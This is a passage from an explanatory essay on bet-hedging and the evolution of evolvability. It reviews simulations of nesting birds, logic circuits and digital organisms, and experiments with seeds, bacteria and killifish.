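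Where floods were fairly common and usually hit the whole population, the birds evolved to nest just above 0.4, though they lost about 40 percent of their chicks in ordinary years as a result. Where floods hit only some of the nests, or each bird nested several times, they evolved to nest on the ground. Kelly had anticipated this exception with the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Such a gambler should maximise his average winnings. Similarly, losses that hit only some nests add up within a generation instead of multiplying from one generation to the next.

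After 2,000 generations, Haaland and Botero changed the floods. More frequent or more widespread floods did not harm the birds that nested high, but often drove the ground-nesters to extinction. When floods reached a height of 0.5, the ground-nesters were unaffected, because floods had always destroyed their nests. The high-nesters often died out, because predators and floods had together eliminated nearly all the variation in their nest height and hardly any birds nested high enough.

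Populations could also lose the hedge during long periods without floods. In years without floods, a ground-nester raised about 1.67 times as many chicks as a bird nesting at 0.4. When floods came only about once in 20 years, ground-nesting mutants often took over between floods, and the next flood destroyed the population. More frequent floods improved these populations' chances of survival.

### Seeds, bacteria and killifish

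Variation among offspring is easy to find, but it may not be hedging. Tal and Tran point out that a population can look diverse because its members have different genes, each suited to a different place. Offspring also vary because development is never exact. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* describes the biologist Simons's six-level scale of evidence, which runs from identifying a possible hedging trait to showing that the trait's variation matches what theory predicts for the environment. It places its own evidence from flies at the third level.

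Desert annuals provide the best evidence in nature. Some of their seeds stay dormant even when conditions are right for germination, so a drought that kills this year's seedlings doesn't end the lineage. *Non-genetic variability* (Levien, Min and colleagues, 2020) describes the ecologist Venable's analysis of 22 years of data from Arizona. Species whose success varied more from year to year germinated a smaller fraction of their seeds, as the theory predicts. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* (Abley, Goswami and Locke, 2024) reports that the spread of germination times in these plants also fits predictions of the best strategy for their environment.

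Abley and colleagues tested how such a spread could help, using lines of thale cress whose seeds were almost genetically identical. Some lines germinated nearly all at once, while others germinated over a much longer period. A half-hour heat shock of about 49°C killed seedlings but not ungerminated seeds. When the shock came five or eight days after sowing, a larger share of plants from the variable lines survived. The experiment shows that variation in germination time can save a lineage from a sudden disaster, but not that thale cress evolved it for this purpose.

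Other plants fit the theory less well. *Physical Dormancy Release in Medicago truncatula Seeds Is Related to Environmental Variations* reports no clear relationship between climate and average dormancy in a wild relative of alfalfa, and cites similar results for wild lupins. It also lists several species in which seeds from drier places are more dormant. In *Dormancy-Related Seed Positional Effect in Two Populations of an Annual Grass*, wild oats from the desert were more dormant than Mediterranean ones under controlled conditions, but only slightly so under natural conditions. The variation in dormancy probably began as a by-product of competition between developing seeds, and only later became useful in the desert.

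Bacteria provide stronger evidence about the mechanism. In the 1940s, J. W. Bigger found that about one in a million *Staphylococcus* bacteria survived treatment with penicillin. Nathalie Balaban and colleagues later grew *E. coli* in tiny channels, treated it with the antibiotic ampicillin and traced the survivors through recordings made before the treatment. These cells, known as persisters, had appeared at random before the drug arrived. They grow slowly or not at all, but can later return to normal growth and rebuild the population.

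If one cell in a million is dormant, the population's growth falls by only about a millionth. If an antibiotic then kills all but the dormant cells in a population of a billion, about a thousand remain, and 20 doublings restore the original number. Persistence can therefore protect a population while barely slowing its growth. But Levien and colleagues caution that not all variation among cells is beneficial. The growth rates of individual *E. coli* cells differ by only about 6 to 18 percent, which may be noise that evolution has reduced but not eliminated.

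Several killifish species live in pools that dry up every year, and only their eggs survive, buried in the mud. If an egg hatches after a brief shower, the pool may dry out again before the fish can breed. Rowiński, Sowersby and colleagues (2021), in *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability*, therefore expected killifish to hedge too, with more varied development times in species from places with less predictable rainfall. They compared seven species at three temperatures and found large differences between them, but no clear relationship with how predictable the rainfall was.

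The result is weak evidence against a simple link between rainfall and development time. With only seven species, the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. Only 614 of the 2,567 eggs survived long enough to be included, and Rowiński and colleagues kept the eggs in water instead of mud. They also measured only one of the ways killifish might hedge. An earlier study of two species also found no difference in average development time between populations, but it found more fast-developing embryos in drier regions.

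### What no mix can cover

The lineage with the higher long-run growth rate may take a long time to become the larger one. In the original climate, the 60:40 mix has a slightly higher long-run growth rate than the 50:50 mix, but after ten years there is still a 37 percent chance that the 50:50 lineage is larger. Rivoire and Leibler note that over a single generation the best strategy may be to maximise the average, which here means producing only wet-year seeds.

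Tal and Tran studied contests between two lineages over limited periods. If extinction was unlikely, the mix with the highest long-run growth rate was the only one that neither lineage could gain by abandoning, however long the contest lasted. If a lineage died out whenever it fell below a fairly high minimum size, the best mix could shift, and sometimes there was no stable solution.

Small populations also have trouble hedging against rare conditions. If 1 percent of seeds suit dry years, a population of 50 seeds has a 60 percent chance of containing none of them. A dry year would then end the lineage, even though its genes can produce seeds that survive one.

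A mix of types doesn't help if none of them suits the new conditions. Suppose seawater floods the plants' habitat and kills both wet-year and dry-year seeds. The old mix had no salt-tolerant seeds, so the divergence is infinite, and the lineage survives only if a suitable mutation or migrant appears in time. The birds above the old flood level faced a similar problem when the water rose.

A lineage can't avoid this by preparing for every kind of year, because each extra type takes seeds away from the others. If the plants divided their seeds equally among four types, each suited to a different kind of year, only a quarter of the seeds would survive each year. With four offspring per survivor, the population would hold steady. With five types, it would shrink by 20 percent a year, even if every year suited one of the types.

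## Can a history of changes prepare a lineage for new ones?

Bet-hedging works if some offspring already suit the new conditions. Otherwise the lineage has to adapt after the change, and how fast it adapts depends on which mutations are likely to arise. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful new variation evolvability. They disagree about whether natural selection can improve it, because selection favours what suits present conditions and can't preserve a gene because it will be useful after the next change. But if similar changes have happened many times, the organisms alive today descend from those that adapted in time, and may have inherited whatever made adapting easy.

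Because of how real organisms are built, random mutations often seem to change them in potentially useful ways. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart call this facilitated variation. For example, many different mutations can change the shape of a finch's beak by altering the concentration of a single growth factor.

### Circuits with replaceable parts

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, used simulations to ask how such an arrangement could evolve. In one of them, a population of 5,000 logic circuits had to compute an output from four inputs, x, y, w and z, each either 0 or 1. A genome of 104 bits determined the wiring of each circuit, and circuits that gave the right output more often left more offspring. One of the tasks was

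(x XOR y) OR (w XOR z)

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ, EQ gives 1 if they are the same, and OR gives 1 if at least one of them is 1. Every 20 generations, Parter and colleagues changed the task by replacing one XOR with EQ or by changing it back. Each replacement reverses the correct output for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a perfect circuit becomes wrong for half of them. Other populations had the same task for all 100,000 generations.

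After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing tasks could adapt to each switch with one or two mutations, often within a single generation. When the task changed for the populations that had evolved under a constant one, they needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to adapt.

The number of mutations matters because the right ones have to occur by chance. Each bit had a 0.7/104 chance of mutating, so any particular mutation appeared in about 34 of the 5,000 offspring in each generation. A particular pair appeared together in only about one offspring every four generations.

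The changing tasks had also produced circuits with separate parts. One part compared x with y, another compared w with z, and a third combined the results. A few positions in the genome worked as switches, where one mutation could turn an XOR into an EQ while hardly affecting the rest of the circuit. The circuits from the constant task gave equally correct answers but had no such division. The populations with changing tasks adapted quickly because each circuit was close to the alternatives. They didn't do it by keeping a stock of different circuits, since they were less genetically varied than the populations with the constant task.

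### What counted as new?

Parter and colleagues then set tasks that were new to all the circuits. Some combined familiar parts in a new way. For a population whose earlier tasks had each contained only one EQ, (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z) would be a new combination. Other tasks included one unfamiliar part, such as an AND where there had always been an XOR or EQ.

Equal numbers of circuits from the two histories competed in a mixed population. Descendants of circuits that had evolved under changing tasks took over in about 75 percent of runs on new combinations and about 70 percent on tasks with an unfamiliar part. On randomly chosen tasks, circuits from both histories did equally well. In a parallel simulation, RNA molecules evolved to fold into particular shapes. A history of change helped them with new combinations, but not significantly with unfamiliar parts.

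All the new tasks on which the circuits did better still had the form

f(g(x, y), h(w, z))

where f, g and h are each functions of two inputs. Only 520 of the 65,536 possible functions of four inputs have this form, or fewer than 1 percent. The circuits were therefore ready for new members of a small family of tasks, not for new tasks in general.

The adaptable circuits usually had more gates than the task required. When Parter and colleagues kept the task constant and gave smaller circuits a slight advantage, their readiness to adapt declined within a few tens of generations.

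### One environment per generation

Organisms can also respond to a change without a new mutation, through developmental plasticity. Plasticity seems hard to evolve when each individual meets only one environment, because the ability to cope with other environments doesn't benefit that individual. Selection should remove the ability if it reduces fitness at all.

Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, showed that it can evolve anyway. Each of their simulated organisms developed a trait

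P = a + b × C

Each organism had a trait equal to a + bC, where C was a cue from the environment and a and b were inherited. An organism with b = 0 ignored the cue. The ten environments had different cues, but the best trait was always 6 − 2C, so an organism with a = 6 and b = −2 would have suited them all. Organisms incurred a penalty in proportion to the size of b.

When the environment changed every generation, the population evolved the response that suited all ten environments. When it changed only every 4,000 generations, b kept returning to zero and the population had to adapt again after each change.

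For example, suppose a population has a = 4 and b = 0, which suits a cue of 1. The cue then becomes 2, so the best trait falls from 4 to 2. At first, selection favours mutations that lower either a or b, and the population might reach the new best trait with a = 3.6 and b = −0.8, which brings b closer to the ideal of −2. If conditions then stay the same, selection will gradually remove the penalty by moving the population to a = 2 and b = 0, which produces the same trait. If conditions change again before then, the population keeps some of its flexibility and can build on it.

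Rago and colleagues find that a flexible response evolves only if a population accumulates little genetic change in each environment. This can happen because the environment changes rapidly or because the population evolves slowly. When each environment lasted 4,000 generations but mutations were only a hundredth as large, the flexible response still evolved, though it took much longer. It also evolved when the whole population shared a single genotype at any given time, so it didn't require flexible and inflexible lineages to compete across many environments.

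Biologists have found little evidence that plasticity directly reduces fitness, as it does in the model. Rago and colleagues argue that unreliable cues would have a similar effect, since they can also make a flexible organism do worse in its current environment.

### Old conditions and new ones

Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, studied self-copying computer programs that couldn't sense their environment and so had to rely on mutation. Each program was 100 instructions long, and the world had room for 22,500 of them. The environment alternated between two states, A and B, about every 3, 30 or 300 generations, depending on the treatment. Three tasks gave a program more processing time in state A but less in state B, and three others did the reverse. In other treatments, the environment stayed constant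 or the rewarded tasks changed at random about every 30 generations.

After 30,000 generations, Kumawat and colleagues took the most common program in each population and made every possible change to one or two of its instructions, producing over three million mutants per program. When the environment had alternated every 30 generations, a median of about 45,800 of these mutants were perfectly suited to the other state, compared with about 4,600 when it had alternated every 300 generations. The lineages with the 30-generation history also adapted faster after a switch, taking about a third of a generation instead of two generations.

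This did not help them in new conditions. When Kumawat and colleagues moved the programs to an environment that rewarded 127 unfamiliar tasks, programs with the same mutation rate did about equally well regardless of their history.

The results differed in a second experiment, in which mutation rates could evolve. The rate started at 0.001 per copied instruction. The median stayed at about 0.0009 when the environment alternated every 30 generations, but fell to about 0.000007 in constant state A. In the new environment, programs whose environment had alternated every 30 generations acquired a median of 42.3 tasks, compared with 30 for their original ancestor and 17.9 for programs whose environment had alternated every 3 generations. The table combines the two experiments.

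| History | Mutants suited to the other state | Unfamiliar tasks acquired, compared with the ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Constant state A | 1 | Fewer |
| Regular alternation every 30 generations | 45,800 | More |
| Random changes every 30 generations | 16 | More |

Regular change was therefore necessary for returning quickly to old conditions but not for coping with new ones, which required only that change was neither too fast nor too slow. Kumawat and colleagues transferred the evolved mutation rates to programs from the first experiment and reproduced the differences between histories, confirming that the mutation rate was responsible for the ability to cope with new conditions.

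*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reports both kinds of adaptation in real bacteria. The bacterial lineages had to switch repeatedly, by mutation, between forming a cellulose mat and not forming one. When a lineage failed, a copy of a surviving lineage replaced it. Of four populations, one died out and two lost the ability to repair some copying errors, which made their mutation rates 300 and 350 times higher.

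The fourth evolved a way to turn a gene off and on by mutation. Gaining an extra copy of a seven-letter DNA sequence stopped the gene from working, and losing the copy restored it. Repeated sequences are prone to such copying errors, and the mutation rate at this spot eventually rose about 10,000-fold without increasing elsewhere. As these mutations became common, the share of lineages that failed at each switch fell from 26 to 10 percent.

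Barnett and colleagues think this outcome depended on replacing failed lineages, and that such strict conditions are rare in nature. Bacteria that must keep evading an immune system may be an exception, and many of them have similar mutation-prone sequences.

### When a history of change hinders

Most such studies use one pair of alternating environments. Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) compared 105 pairs in *The variability of evolvability*. Each simulated organism was a row of 22 cells that built up a pattern step by step, and its fitness depended on how closely the result matched a target. The two targets in a pair came from applying the same simple rule to different starting rows, and each organism began developing from the current target's starting row. Combining 15 rules with seven pairs of starting rows gave the 105 pairs of environments. Each run lasted 10,000 generations, and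 the target switched every 300.

In some pairs, populations with alternating targets reached a higher maximum fitness than populations that had only one of the targets throughout, and in others they reached a lower one. Maximum fitness showed no overall tendency either way, but average fitness tended to be higher with alternation. Petak used fruit flies to illustrate the difference between pairs for the University of Vermont. Alternating heat and cold might help the flies adapt to both, while a long rainy period might undo their adaptation to drought.

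Petak and colleagues traced part of the difference to the genomes the population had evolved by the time the target changed. Under one rule, many mutants of the best organism were fitter than their parent under the next target. Under another, almost no mutations affected fitness under the next target, so selection had almost nothing to act on, and the population was worse placed to adapt than one starting from random genomes. In 13 pairs they examined closely, the spread in mutants' fitness under the next target accounted for about half of the variation in whether alternation helped.

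For two of the rules, organisms evolved to use the starting row as a cue, so the same genome could produce both targets. Some could also produce the right pattern from starting rows that none of their ancestors had encountered. For two other rules, each genome suited only one target, but a growing share of its mutants did better than their parent after the target switched.

These results are compatible with those of Parter and colleagues, whose tasks differed in parts that a circuit could swap with one or two mutations. Petak's targets also shared a common structure, but many populations never evolved a way to use it. Shared structure therefore helps only if organisms can build it into their development and selection leads them to do so.

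The rate of environmental change that best prepares a lineage also depends on the organism. Rago's organisms could follow a change every generation because they had a cue. Kumawat's had none, so they needed enough time between switches for useful mutations to spread. In both cases, selection can remove the preparation if conditions stay the same for too long.

### Induction over changes

A prepared lineage can do well in a changing environment as long as the changes follow a pattern. Barnett and colleagues expect mutations to be biased in a useful direction only if future environments resemble past ones. Rago and colleagues say that flexible organisms can cope with unfamiliar environments "as long as regularities remain the same".

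Suppose Rago's organisms meet a cue of 5 for the first time. If the best trait is still 6 − 2C, it is now −4, and the flexible organisms develop it even though none of their ancestors needed it. But if the relation has reversed to 6 + 2C, the best trait is 16. The flexible organisms still develop −4 and miss by 20, while inflexible ones with a trait of 4 miss by 12.

The earlier changes can't show which of these will happen. Parter's circuits went through about 5,000 periods of 20 generations, and every task had the form f(g(x, y), h(w, z)). This record is equally consistent with tasks always having that form and with tasks having it for 5,000 periods and being random afterwards. Selection would have produced the same circuits in either case, just as creatures that expect green emeralds and creatures that expect grue ones survive equally well until the date arrives.

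The problem of induction therefore applies to changes as well as states. A lineage also has less evidence about changes, since 100,000 generations contained only 5,000 changes of task. Still, if the pattern of change lasts, the preparation can help a lineage survive in an environment where the assumption that the next state will be like the last regularly fails. *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017) links evolvability to the way learning systems generalise from examples, and those systems' success also depends on what they meet next.

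### More mutations of every kind

A high mutation rate may be useful even if the next change is unlike any earlier one. Kumawat's experiment supports this, because programs with a history of random changes also did well on the unfamiliar tasks. A high rate helps only if some mutation is useful in the new conditions and those conditions last long enough for it to spread, but this is a much weaker requirement than a repeated pattern.

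The cost is that, as *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* notes, most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. In a program of 100 instructions, the share of offspring without any mutation is

(1 − u)^100

where u is the mutation rate per instruction. At a rate of 0.001, about 90 percent of offspring are exact copies. At 0.01 the figure is 37 percent, and at 0.0316, the highest starting rate Kumawat and colleagues used, it is 4 percent. Many mutations are harmless, so the actual losses are smaller, but in a stable environment a program that already works well has little to gain from them.

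Selection therefore tends to lower the mutation rate while conditions are stable, as it did in Kumawat's constant environments. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that in *E. coli* that had evolved high mutation rates under ethanol stress, the rates fell quickly while the ethanol concentration stayed constant. A long stable period can thus remove this general preparation as well as the more specific kind.

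A lineage that keeps a high mutation rate may lose abilities it isn't using. In a long-running experiment with *E. coli*, populations with high mutation rates became worse at growing in other environments, and *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* calls a raised rate "an ill-fated long-term strategy". But *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli* reports a shorter experiment in which high-mutation strains grew better than ordinary ones on a range of other nutrients.

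The damage can also be slow to appear. Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020), in *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, followed *E. coli* in the guts of mice. Some lineages evolved mutation rates about 1,000 times the normal rate, yet persisted alongside others for more than 1,000 generations. The pattern of mutations suggested that each harmful mutation lowered fitness by at most about 0.01 percent per generation.

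The genetic switch in Barnett's bacteria avoids most of this drawback because only one spot in the genome mutates quickly. It can also help indirectly with other challenges. Mutations elsewhere accompanied 21 percent of the switches made this way during the longer growth phase, compared with 6 percent of the other switches, and some of these mutations were beneficial. Cells that switch early have more time to adapt in other ways, but only if they face the challenge the switch evolved to meet.
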